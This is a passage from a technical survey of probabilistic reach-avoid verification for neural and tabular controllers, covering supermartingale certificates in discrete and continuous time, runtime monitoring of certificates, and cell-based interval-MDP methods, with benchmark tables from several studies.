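The main experiment uses the three tasks from 2023 and a harder version of the linear system. In the harder version, runs start with x₁ in [−1.4, −1.3] or [1.3, 1.4] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The target is the same square around the origin as before, but there is now an unsafe block on each side of it, where |x₁| is between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ is in [−0.2, 0.2], so the direct path from the start to the target passes through a block.

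Badings and colleagues set seven target probabilities for every task: 80, 90, 95, 99, 99.9, 99.99 and 99.9999 percent. As with the baseline figures in the previous section, a probability counted as certified if at least eight of ten attempts, each with a different random seed, succeeded within 30 minutes. The controller and the certificate each have three hidden layers of 128 units. Each attempt starts with a controller trained with PPO for less than 30 seconds, and the reported times exclude this training.

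They also switched the two improvements on and off. These are the average times in seconds on the pendulum. A dash means the probability counted as failed.

| Method | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms and tighter constants | 77 | 71 | 72 | 85 | 99 | 107 | 137 |
| Logarithms only | 226 | 229 | 235 | 216 | 221 | 239 | 218 |
| Tighter constants only | 108 | 191 | – | – | – | – | – |
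| Neither (baseline) | 721 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

With logarithms alone, the time hardly depends on the probability. Tighter constants alone make the lower probabilities much faster to certify, but fail at 95 percent and above. The next table gives the highest probability that each method certified on each task, with the average time.

| Task | Both | Logarithms only | Tighter constants only | Neither |
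|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9999%, 42 s | 99.9999%, 51 s | 99.99%, 545 s | 99.9%, 699 s |
| Linear system with blocks | 99.9999%, 175 s | 99%, 668 s | None | None |
| Pendulum | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 218 s | 90%, 191 s | 80%, 721 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 227 s | 99%, 391 s | 80%, 252 s |

On the three original tasks, the logarithms account for the high probabilities, and the tighter constants mostly save time. The version with blocks needs both. Its certificates are by far the steepest, with an average computed constant of 545 at 99.9999 percent, so a loose estimate does more harm there.

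The certified probabilities are round numbers because Badings and colleagues chose them in advance as targets, and the program stops once it has proved its target. Nothing failed at 99.9999 percent on the two-variable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show the highest probability the full method can certify. Higher probabilities were not consistently harder to certify. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80 percent and 42 at 99.9999, and on obstacle avoidance two of the ten attempts ran out of time at 80 percent but not at 90.

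### Why the baseline reached only 80 percent

The baseline reimplements the 2023 method, with which Žikelić and colleagues certified 92.1 percent on the pendulum. The baseline had less time and had to succeed repeatedly. It was also tested only at widely spaced probabilities. The next one after 80 percent was 90, so a baseline that could reliably certify 89 percent would be recorded as 80.

The programs also differ. The 2023 learner penalised networks with large Lipschitz constants to make the grid check easier. Badings and colleagues left this penalty out because it made no substantial difference when combined with their improvements. The baseline still has some protection against large constants, because PPO training penalises them in the initial controller and the learner's penalty for the fourth condition grows with them. It is unclear whether the missing penalty would have raised the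 baseline's result. The baseline's networks also have an extra hidden layer, which adds a factor to the product of layer constants.

The comparison between the four methods is still a fair test of the two improvements, since everything else is the same. The published 92.1 percent is the better starting point for measuring progress since 2023. By that measure, the pendulum's failure bound fell from 7.9 percent to 0.0001 percent, a factor of 79,000.

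### Controllers from other training algorithms

Badings and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the initial controller. They trained controllers with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C) for ten thousand, a hundred thousand or a million steps, then ran the full method at 99.9999 percent. None of these algorithms is designed to keep the controller's Lipschitz constant small.

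The outcome on the pendulum depended on two of the learner's settings, the weight of the penalty for violating the third condition and the grid size that this penalty assumes. With one pair of settings, five of the twelve combinations of algorithm and training length counted as failed. None did with another pair, though the average times rose to between 334 and 708 seconds. However, the second pair failed on the linear system with blocks for some controllers trained for a million steps, where the first pair had worked. Badings and colleagues conclude that the method is reasonably robust to the initial controller, but that it is hard to find settings that work for all tasks.

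In all these experiments, the learner also adjusts the controller, at a tenth of the certificate's learning rate. The 99.9999 percent bounds are therefore not evidence that a controller trained only with TRPO or SAC would be certified at that level. The study does not report how much the final controllers differ from the initial ones.

### Three variables, and the drone

The method begins to have difficulty on three larger tasks, all with an infinite horizon. The triple integrator is a linear system like the earlier one, with a third variable and a single control. The planar robot has a position (x₁, x₂) and a speed x₃, and its controls are acceleration and direction. The drone is in effect a point that accelerates in a plane, with some drag and a small force that depends on its position. It has two position coordinates, x₁ and x₃, with speeds x₂ and x₄.

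| | Triple integrator | Planar robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| State space | All variables in [−1, 1] | All variables in [−1, 1] | All variables in [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Start set | x₁ and x₂ both in [0.2, 0.25] or both in [−0.25, −0.2]; x₃ in [−0.1, 0.1] | x₁ in [0.4, 0.6]; x₂ in [−0.8, −0.6]; x₃ in [−0.1, 0.1] | x₁ and x₃ in [−0.45, −0.35]; x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]; x₄ in [0.25, 0.35] |
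| Target set | All variables in [−0.2, 0.2] | x₁ in [−1, −0.6]; x₂ in [0.6, 1]; any speed | x₁ and x₃ in [0.3, 0.5]; any speeds |
| Unsafe set | x₁ and x₂ both ≥ 0.9 with x₃ ≥ 0, or both ≤ −0.9 with x₃ ≤ 0 | Four rectangles in the plane: one between start and target, three along the edges | x₁ ≥ 0.2 with x₃ ≤ 0.3; x₁ in [0, 0.2] with x₃ ≤ 0.1; a strip at high x₃ where x₁ ≤ 0 |
| Largest disturbance per step | 0.01 on x₁ and x₂, 0.005 on x₃ | 0.01 on x₁ and x₂ | 0.01 on each speed |
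| Highest certified bound | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Time | 454 s on average | 400 s on average | Up to 90 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

(The published definitions have two apparent misprints. The planar robot's equations contain x₂ where its speed x₃ would make sense, and the limits of the drone's last unsafe strip, 0.4 and 0.3, are in the wrong order. Anyone who wants to rely on these two bounds should first look up which model the program used.)

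On the triple integrator, using the logarithms alone also certifies 99.9999 percent, but takes almost 1,200 seconds. On the planar robot, only the full method certifies even 80 percent within half an hour. It fails at 99.9999 percent, so this is the only task where the results show an upper limit under the standard rule.

Badings and colleagues call the drone experiment preliminary. They allowed three times as long as for the other tasks, used smaller networks with two hidden layers, and succeeded with half of the seeds, which would count as a failure under the rule for the other tasks. The bound is still as valid as the others, because a failed search on one seed does not weaken a proof found on another. But someone who wants a certified controller for this drone should expect to run the program about twice, at up to 90 minutes each time.

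### Small, bounded disturbances

The random numbers in all seven tasks come from the previous section's triangular distribution, so they lie between -1 and 1, and the models scale most of them down to 0.01 or less. Many of the tasks are therefore much easier than a reader might expect from a bound of 99.9999 percent.

On the pendulum, the motor can set the angular speed to any value between −0.6 and 0.6 in one step, with an error of at most 0.02. A controller can therefore swing toward upright at a speed of 0.6 until the angle is below 0.18, and then stop. This reaches the target within ten steps from every start state, under any disturbance. On the triple integrator, a single control of −0.205 from the positive corner, or +0.205 from the negative one, is enough. The linear system with blocks also has a simple solution: with the control −(x₁ + 0.45x₂)/0.675, limited to [−1, 1], the state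 passes above or below the block and reaches the target within 40 steps.

So for these tasks there are controllers that succeed with probability one. The learned controllers may too, and the failure bound of one in a million doesn't estimate how often they fail. A worst-case argument without probabilities could prove more for the simple controllers above than any RASM can, since a RASM never certifies exactly 100 percent when there is an unsafe set. Gaussian noise would change this, because a gust large enough to cause failure would always have some probability. Badings and colleagues assume bounded disturbances throughout and name changes in the dynamics as future work.

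### Work from 2026

As of December 2026, these still appear to be the highest published bounds for the seven tasks. Later research has mostly gone in other directions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and a certificate together for continuous-time systems, and *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change over time.

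*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) returns to the networks themselves and examines what happens to their certificates when the model is wrong. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues took 16 controller-certificate pairs from the experiments above, including two for the pendulum and two for the triple integrator. They built a monitor that watches a single run and raises an alarm when the certificate no longer seems to fall on average as it should.

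A single step can't show whether the condition has failed, because even a valid certificate sometimes rises by chance. The monitor therefore places bets, starting with one unit of money and gaining whenever the certificate rises more than it should. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, so the monitor's wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. The inequality that proves the RASM bound also shows that this wealth has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An alarm set at 20 units therefore goes off falsely in at most 5 percent of runs, however long they last.

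To get runs long enough for this, Giacobbe and colleagues slowed the movement in each model to a twentieth of its original speed, scaled down the noise, and weakened some of the controllers. They then added disturbances that the certificates did not cover: random torques on the pendulum, a constant bias in the triple integrator's control, faulty sensors on the linear system, and slippery ground for obstacle avoidance. The best version of the monitor raised an alarm in 43 percent of these runs, and two simpler versions did so in about 11 percent. The alarms cannot all be attributed to the added disturbances, because the slowed models already differ from the certified ones.

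An alarm means that the guarantee has probably lapsed, but the system may still reach its target safely. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the guarantee still holds. In a separate test on a linear system without a neural network, Giacobbe and colleagues cut the controller's strength by 5 percent, which violated the certificate's condition at every step. The best of the three monitors detected the violation in 19 of 50 runs.

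## Neural controllers in continuous time

A proof for a discrete-time model covers the state at each step but not in between. A robot could clip an obstacle and be clear of it by the next step. This can happen quite often when continuous random noise drives the state. If the state is one standard deviation of a step's noise away from the unsafe set at two consecutive steps, the probability that it crossed the boundary between them is e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

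Cutting time into steps also changes the dynamics. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) compares a noisy system that decays at a rate of ½ with its discrete version, which uses steps of one time unit. Without noise, the continuous system loses 39 percent of its value per unit of time and the discrete one loses 50 percent. With noise, their long-run variances are 1 and 4/3. Shorter steps reduce these errors, but a proof about the discrete model does not bound them. Neustroev and colleagues presented the first method for proving bounds with neural certificates directly in continuous time.

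### Drift and diffusion

The model is now a stochastic differential equation:

dX = f(X, u) dt + g(X) dW, where u = π(X)

The drift f is the velocity the state would have without noise, and the diffusion g sets the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the interval. Over a short time h, the state therefore moves by about f · h plus g · √h times a standard normal number. When h = 0.0001, √h is 0.01, which is 100 times larger, so noise dominates over very short times. The normal number can be arbitrarily large, so the disturbance has no upper limit.

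### The generator condition

The RASM of Žikelić and colleagues has to fall on average at every step. A continuous-time certificate has to fall on average per unit of time, and the generator G measures this. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, defines it as a limit over ever shorter times h:

GV(x) = lim (E[V(X_h)] − V(x)) / h, for a run that starts at x

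With one state variable, GV = f · V′ + ½g² · V″. The first term is the change in V along the drift. The second comes from the noise. Where V curves upward, random movements of equal size in both directions raise V on average. With several variables, the formula uses all first and second derivatives of V.

A certificate is a twice differentiable function V ≥ 0 that is at most α on the start set and at least β on the unsafe set. It must also satisfy GV ≤ −ε, for some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V is below β. The reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − α/β.

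As in the discrete-time proof, stop the run when it enters the target or V reaches β, and call this time τ. Dynkin's formula gives the average value at any time t:

E[V at time min(t, τ)] = V(x₀) + E[the integral of GV up to min(t, τ)]

The integral is at most −ε times the elapsed time, and V is nonnegative, so the expected value of τ is at most V(x₀)/ε. The run therefore ends with probability one, and, as before, the maximal inequality bounds the probability that V reaches β by α/β.

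Suppose the cart slides continuously with a drift of −1 and a diffusion of 1. The target is at 0, the drop is at 3, and runs start at positions up to 2. V(x) = x has GV = −1 and gives a bound of 1/3. V(x) = eˣ − 1 has GV = −½eˣ and gives a bound of 0.665. V(x) = e²ˣ − 1 has GV = 0, which narrowly fails the condition. Exponents slightly below 2 satisfy it and give bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability of 0.867.

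The generator depends only on the derivatives of V at a single state, so the verifier no longer has to split up the range of the disturbance to bound an average. But V must have second derivatives, which rules out networks built from max(0, z), and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on those derivatives.

### Two benchmarks at 95 percent

Neustroev and colleagues certify that the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set and then stays in the target forever, with a separate minimum probability for each part. Their certificate uses a second, lower pair of levels a < b for staying in the target. V may be below b only inside the target, where it must keep decreasing on average until it reaches a. The claimed probability of staying is 1 − a/b.

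The controller is fixed, but otherwise a learner and a verifier alternate as in the discrete-time programs. The verifier now uses interval arithmetic to bound GV as well as V on each cell. Training uses a higher probability target than required, to leave slack for these loose bounds.

The team tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a neural controller and on geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state. The paper's results table contains only running times. *Training with Hard Constraints*, by Chun-Wei Kong and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder, restates both tasks and their 95 percent requirement.

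| | Pendulum | Geometric Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 2 | 2 |
| Controller | Neural network, three hidden layers of 64 units | The formula u = −x |
| State space | Angle in [−2π, 2π], speed in [−20, 20] | Both variables in [−100, 100] |
| Start set | Angle in [3π/4, 5π/4], speed in [−1, 1] | x₁ in [45, 55], x₂ in [−55, −45] |
| Target set | Angle in [−π/2, π/2], speed in [−4, 4] | Both in [−25, 25] |
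| Unsafe set | Angle ≥ 3π/2 with speed ≥ 10, or angle ≤ −3π/2 with speed ≤ −10 | x₁ ≤ −80 |
| Diffusion | 2 on the speed | 0.2 times each variable |
| Horizon | Infinite | Infinite |
| Certified reach-avoid bound | 95% | 95% |
| Average time per verification | 14.9 s | 21.1 s |
| Average verifications per run | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The pendulum starts hanging down, at an angle near π, and the target contains every state above the horizontal with moderate speed. The motor can accelerate the pendulum about eight times as strongly as gravity does, so the controller can lift it directly.

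Two details matter to anyone who wants to rely on these bounds. The theorem considers only states inside the box, and the paper suggests a system that is known to remain there. Brownian noise can push the pendulum out through an edge that does not count as unsafe. Also, the printed rule for choosing which cells to check skips those where V may lie on both sides of β, although the proof needs them. (The code may handle this differently.)

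### Staying in the target

The guarantee of staying in the target cannot hold for this pendulum. The noise acts on its speed in every state, even upright and at rest, so it eventually leaves, just as a system with Gaussian noise eventually leaves a bounded safe set. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, which is true of the geometric Brownian motion but not of the pendulum. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) points out that an earlier infinite-horizon method also assumes vanishing noise.

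The problem is that the conditions do not restrict the generator in states where V is below a, so V can rise out of this region any number of times. Each time, there is only a limited chance that V reaches b before it falls back to a.

In the June 2026 talk *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) discusses a closely related weakness. The value of a supermartingale certificate V along a run need not be a supermartingale, because V can rise on average after the run reaches the target. Neustroev fixes this by stopping the process on arrival, as in the proof above. This is enough for the reach-avoid bound, but not for a claim about staying in the target.

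The certificate also leaves the stopping rule open. A proof can stop the run when V reaches β or when the state enters the unsafe set. Both rules work if V decreases on average everywhere outside the target and unsafe sets. If a program has checked this decrease only where V is below β, as the 2025 method requires, only the first rule works.

Neustroev also covers two smaller repairs. If a trained V is negative somewhere, adding a constant makes it nonnegative, but this can weaken the bound. With α = 1 and β = 20, for example, adding 1 to V lowers the bound from 95 to 90.5 percent. If GV is positive somewhere, the proof can subtract an amount that grows with time.

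Guarantees for a limited time also make sense for a pendulum with constant noise. If GV is at most c, the probability that V reaches β within time T is at most (V(x₀) + cT)/β. In *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake use exponential certificates to bound the probability of leaving a region in a fixed time. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) simplifies the bound and searches for polynomial controllers.

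The bound depends heavily on the form of the certificate. Neustroev's talk includes a two-variable system that spirals toward the origin under constant noise. With a decay rate of 1 and a diffusion of 0.1, the certificate |x|² has a generator of at most 0.02. A run that starts at the origin then leaves the unit circle within time T with probability at most 0.02T, a bound that reaches 1 at T = 50 and is useless from then on. The certificate exp(50|x|²) has a generator of at most 1 and gives a bound of (1 + T)/e⁵⁰, which grows by about 2 × 10⁻²² per unit of time.

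### Building the inequalities into training

Kong and colleagues drop the requirement to stay and change the training. Their first method, Hard-SAT, trains on the worst case in each cell instead of sampled states. It uses interval arithmetic to bound V and GV on every cell, measures how far the worst possible value violates each condition, and adds up the violations. Training ends when the sum reaches zero, which proves that the conditions hold everywhere.

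The program keeps the number of cells manageable by splitting only those with the largest violations and merging neighbours that pass by a wide margin. The controller affects only GV, so the same penalty can train the controller together with V. Kong and colleagues also define the edge of the state space as unsafe, which the 2025 paper does not, so any run that reaches the edge counts as unsafe.

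The first experiment compared Hard-SAT with Neustroev and colleagues' program on fixed controllers, after the checks for staying were removed from the older program. Times and cell counts are averages over five runs, and every success means a 95 percent bound on the reach-avoid probability over an infinite horizon.

| System | State dimension | Older program | Hard-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
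| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Out of memory at 434,186 cells | 11 minutes, 7,319 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Not run | 71 minutes, 61,228 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Not run | 32 hours, 342,208 cells |

Hard-SAT needs far fewer cells, but on the pendulum it is more than three times slower. Its main advantage is that it can handle more dimensions. The five-variable result isn't about a neural controller, because all the geometric Brownian motions in this comparison use the formula u = −x. In every dimension, each variable starts between 45 and 60 in absolute value, and the target is the box from −25 to 25. From three variables on, the only unsafe region inside the state space is near one edge, where every variable except the second is below −80.

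In the second experiment, Hard-SAT also trained the controllers. It certified a 95 percent reach-avoid probability on the pendulum in 291 seconds, using a controller with only eight hidden units and apparently the same sets as before. The other three tasks also have an infinite horizon.

| | Geometric Brownian motion, off-centre target | Lorenz system | XV-15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 2 | 3 | 3 |
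| Controller | 16 hidden units | Linear feedback | 64 hidden units |
| Start set | x₁ in [45, 55], x₂ in [−55, −45] | All variables in [−1, 1] | Airspeed 28 to 32, flight path 8.5° to 10.5°, rotor tilt 58° to 62° |
| Target set | x₁ in [20, 40], x₂ in [−25, 25] | All in [−0.3, 0.3] | Airspeed 65 to 85, flight path −2° to 10°, rotor tilt 25° to 35° |
| Unsafe set | x₁ ≤ −80, or the edge of [−100, 100]² | Any variable at or beyond ±5.5 | Airspeed ≤ 1 or ≥ 99.5, flight path at or beyond ±19°, rotor tilt ≤ 1° or ≥ 89° |
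| Diffusion | 0.2 times each variable | 0.1 on each variable | 0.5 on airspeed, 0.1° on each angle |
| Certified bound | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Time | 342 s | 3.9 hours | 22.8 hours |

The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, but its trained controller is linear. The XV-15 is an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, and its controller is the only neural network in the study certified with more than two state variables. Its start set has an airspeed of about 30 and rotors about 30 degrees from vertical, which is already well into the transition from hover to forward flight, although Kong and colleagues describe the task as starting near hover.

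Their second method uses no cells and handles ten variables. It checks the conditions at 100,000 or a million random states and adjusts only the last layer of V. Both V and GV are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the weights that give the highest β. The conditions then hold, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, everywhere except on a set that a new random state would fall in with probability at most ε. The number of samples needed does not depend on the state dimension.

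The reported probabilities are 99.7 percent on the pendulum and 99.9994 percent on the ten-variable geometric Brownian motion with a million samples. Kong and colleagues say these probabilities are valid only if the conditions also hold on the unchecked set, so they are not certified bounds.

That set can matter a great deal in ten dimensions. For the million-sample result, ε is 0.00013. Seventy percent of the samples come from outside the start, target and unsafe sets, and only about 0.00012 of all samples fall inside the box from −42 to 42 but outside the target. Because this fraction is smaller than ε, the conditions could fail throughout this region without contradicting the guarantee, and every run has to cross it to reach the target.

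The experiment shows that ordinary training on samples was not enough. Before the last layer was adjusted, every trained certificate violated a condition at at least one sampled state.

### What 95 percent means with Brownian noise

Under the bounded disturbances of the previous section, a controller could succeed with probability one, but under Brownian noise it usually can't. The sliding cart falls with probability 0.133 from position 2, even though it always drifts toward the target. If gusts could never push it faster than 0.9, the drift of −1 would always outweigh them, and the cart would be certain to reach the target.

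*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes a published theorem that guaranteed safety with probability one. The counterexample is plain Brownian motion that starts above zero and has to stay there. It satisfies the theorem's condition but eventually goes below zero.

Under their corrected condition, if the noise does not fade near the boundary, the push away from the boundary must grow without limit as the state approaches it, which a motor with limited torque cannot provide. The push must also grow fast enough. With constant noise, a push proportional to 1/√h at distance h can still fail, while one proportional to 1/h is enough if its constant is large enough.

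A positive probability of failure can be extremely small. For the hanging pendulum with the motor off, noise and friction give the speed a standard deviation of about 0.87, while the unsafe corners begin at a speed of 10. Noise alone is very unlikely to cause a failure, although a bad controller could. The two-variable geometric Brownian motion with u = −x spirals inward. Without noise, it would shrink to about 3 percent of its original size by the time it turned toward the unsafe strip.

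As with the round figures in the previous section, the researchers chose the 95 percent in advance. It is therefore no evidence that these controllers are worse than those certified at 99.9999 percent under bounded noise. (In Kong and colleagues' simulations, the jointly trained controllers always succeeded.)

Higher bounds should often be possible. Xue proves that a polynomial certificate exists for any required probability strictly below the true probability at every start state. The theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the sets have smooth boundaries. It does not cover the pendulum, where noise acts only on the speed. It also does not limit the polynomial's degree, so the certificate could have too high a degree to compute.

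## Car, cruise-control and aircraft models divided into cells

The second main method divides the state space into small cells and computes a separate bound for each, whereas a certificate proves its bound with one function over the whole space. The computation starts at the end of the horizon, when a run has either reached its target or not, and works backwards one step at a time. Researchers have applied this method to a vehicle among obstacles, a cruise control and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Most checked a finished controller instead of retraining it for the proof.

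### Two steps on three cells

The cart from the first section can now stop anywhere on its rail. Positions from 0 to 1 form the target cell, positions above 1 and up to 2 form the near cell, and positions above 2 and up to 3 form the far cell. The drop is beyond 3. At each step, the cart moves 1 unit toward the target with probability 0.8, or a gust pushes it half a unit toward the drop with probability 0.2. A run ends when the cart reaches the target cell or the drop.

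Let K be a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target in the remaining steps. With no steps left, K is 1 in the target cell and 0 in the other two.

With one step left, a normal move from anywhere in the near cell ends in the target, and a move with a gust does not. So K = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the near cell. The cart can't reach the target from the far cell in one step, so K = 0 there.

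With two steps left, a normal move from the near cell again reaches the target. A gust takes the cart to a position between 1.5 and 2.5, which could be in the near cell, where K was 0.8, or in the far cell, where it was 0. The recursion has to use the lower value, so K for the near cell stays at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. From the far cell, a normal move leads to the near cell and a gust may lead to the drop, so K = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64.

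These bounds are exact for the worst starts, at positions 2 and 3. With four steps, they are no longer exact. The recursion gives 0.928 for the near cell, while the true probability from position 2 is 0.979. The failure bound of 0.072 is therefore more than three times the true failure probability of 0.021. After a gust from position 2, the cart is at 2.5 and could survive a second gust, but the recursion tracks only the cart's cell and uses the worst position in the far cell.

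With cells half as wide, every move in this example takes one cell exactly onto another, and the error disappears. Cells that are too wide can make the bound useless. If a normal move covers only 0.9 units, the cart moves from position 2 to 1.1, which is still in the near cell, so the recursion must treat the cart as staying there at every step. The bound is then 0 for any horizon, although two normal moves always reach the target from the near cell. A model with short time steps therefore needs small cells.

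In general, if outcome i has probability pᵢ, the recursion is

Kₙ(c) = Σᵢ pᵢ · min Kₙ₋₁(c′)

where n is the number of steps left and the minimum covers every cell c′ that outcome i can reach from cell c. To get a failure bound directly, start with 1 on the unsafe cells and take the maximum instead. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses the same idea for linear systems, giving each transition the worst value in the neighbourhood of the cell where it ends.

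With continuous noise, the probability of moving from one cell to another depends on the exact starting point. A program can compute the lowest and highest probability over all starting points in a cell and store the range. The resulting model, an interval Markov decision process, consists of cells, possible choices and ranges of probabilities. The recursion then uses the worst probabilities within the ranges. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) allows these to differ each time a run returns to the same cell. In the real system, the exact starting point determines the probabilities, so this also makes the bound looser. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) uses a more general model of uncertain transitions to get tighter bounds.

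The cost of the method grows quickly with the number of cells. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which compares verification tools, includes a vehicle model with three state variables, an infinite horizon, 7,938 cells and 30 possible controls. Its transition probabilities take up 7.4 gigabytes. The steps add up to about 50 minutes, of which the recursion that selects the controls takes only 136 seconds. Halving the cell width in each direction would give 8 times as many cells and 64 times as many pairs of cells, which would need over 470 gigabytes if the program stored them all. (The controller here is a table computed on the grid, so the example shows the cost of the method and is not a result about neural controllers.)

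### A vehicle with learned dynamics

In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) learn the equations of motion from data, whereas engineers supplied them in the earlier studies. The model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Where data are scarce, plausible weights give different predictions, so the model is less certain. The next state is the network's prediction from the current state and control, plus Gaussian noise.

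The vehicle is a point mass that moves in a plane, with two position and two speed variables. The controller applies a force between −1 and 1 in each direction, which changes the speed by at most 0.07 per step. The horizon is 50 steps of 0.35 time units. In layout v1, an obstacle is directly between the start and the target. Layout v2 adds two obstacles that block one side, and Zigzag has five interleaving triangles. The cells are 0.02 wide in each position and 0.08 wide in each speed.

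For each cell, the program draws sets of weights from the distribution and puts a small box around each draw. It then uses interval arithmetic to find every state that the vehicle could reach from the cell, for all weights in the box and all noise within a fixed range. If every such state has a bound of at least v at the next step, the program accepts the box. In its simplest form, the new bound is

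K = v · 0.99⁴ · P(accepted boxes)

The factor 0.99⁴, about 0.96, is the probability that the noise stays within the range in all four variables. The recursion counts any larger noise as a failure, even where it would do no harm, and applies the factor at every step. The bound is therefore at most 0.67 for a cell at least ten steps from the target, and at most 0.13 for one at least 50 steps away. Making the range about 1.5 times as wide would raise 0.99 to 0.9999 and the 50-step limit to 0.98. But it would also enlarge the set of states the vehicle could reach, so the program might accept fewer boxes.

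The accepted boxes also lower the bound, because their total probability is usually below 1 and the bounds for successive steps multiply. If the boxes held 98 percent of the probability at every step, the bound would fall to 0.36 after 50 steps, even without the noise factor.

Wicker and colleagues compared two controllers for each layout. They trained one to move toward the target and away from obstacles, without regard to the proof. For the other, they tried 100 possible forces in every cell at every step and kept the force that gave the highest bound. Both controllers are lookup tables with one action per cell, so the neural network in these experiments is the vehicle model, not the controller.

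| Layout | Controller | Average bound over all states | States with a bound above 0 | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Trained | 0.212 | 63.9% | 78.9% |
| v1 | Chosen for the bound | 0.789 | 80.8% | 94% |
| v2 | Trained | 0.192 | 48.4% | 80.5% |
| v2 | Chosen for the bound | 0.597 | 62.4% | 94% |
| Zigzag | Trained | 0.189 | 19.3% | 81.5% |
| Zigzag | Chosen for the bound | 0.710 | 91.0% | 100% |

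Choosing the controller to improve the bound raises the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. The new controllers also succeed more often in simulation, so they are better as well as easier to certify.

The averages are not certified bounds. In every row, some states have a bound of 0, so the certified bound for the whole state space is also 0. A smaller set of starting states could have a much higher bound.

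The published averages also appear to leave out the noise factor. On v1, the trained controller averages 0.212, so target cells, which have a bound of 1, make up at most 21.2 percent of states. The other controller has a positive bound in 80.8 percent of states. Even if all of those outside the target were one step away from it, the factor would limit its average to 0.785, below the reported 0.789. Cells farther away would lower the limit further. This assumes both averages cover the same states, but the printed algorithm for choosing the controls also omits the factor. Without it, the values don't account for a chance of up to 4 percent per step that the noise exceeds its range.

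### What the learned model leaves out

All of these values describe the learned model, and they can rise simply because its predictions are less uncertain. Wicker and colleagues fitted the v1 model with two standard techniques, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. For the trained controller, the average bound was 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference. Variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher value is not evidence of a safer vehicle. With the controllers chosen for the bound, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.789 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.762 with variational inference.

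The model also draws new weights at every step, while a real vehicle keeps the same dynamics throughout a run. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of drawing weights that make the vehicle turn too weakly, and the vehicle hits a wall after three weak turns in a row. The probability of a crash over three turns is 0.001 if the weights are redrawn for each turn, but 0.1 if they stay fixed. Redrawing the weights can also overstate the risk. If a single weak turn is enough for a crash, the probability over three turns is 0.271 with redrawn weights and still 0.1 with fixed weights.

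Some of the looseness in the bounds comes from the computation rather than the model. The average bound over half of the v1 state space was 0.811 with one hidden layer of 12 neurons, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weights for the three-layer network raised the average to 0.867 but made the computation 1.5 times as long. Certifying one layout over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and choosing a controller took eight.

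An experiment in the appendix goes up to 48 dimensions and still gives a bound of about 0.5. But it covers only a single step toward a nearby goal, so errors cannot accumulate and the program needs only the neighbouring cells. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that certifying the entire state space is infeasible at that size.

### Cruise control with a randomised controller

Bacci and Parker studied controllers that choose from a short list of actions. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a fault makes the system carry out an action twice with probability 0.2. Seven steps from a single start state allow at most 128 different sequences of faults, and a computer can check them all, but covering infinitely many start states is hard.

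The program MOSAIC splits a box of states until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. It then moves every piece forward under both possible outcomes and encloses the results in new boxes. After seven steps, the recursion runs back through the tree of boxes. The tests used a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a cart balancing a pole, which has four. The published results are maps of failure bounds over the start states, with no single value for the whole set. Some regions have a failure bound of 0. The pendulum needed up to 225,000 boxes after refinement, and the cart about 75,000.

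In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) study networks that assign a probability to each action, and the controller samples its action from these probabilities. The physics is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the controller. The bounds cover only safety, not reaching a target.

| | Bouncing ball | Cruise control | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
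| State variables | Height and speed | Positions and speeds of two cars | Angle and angular speed |
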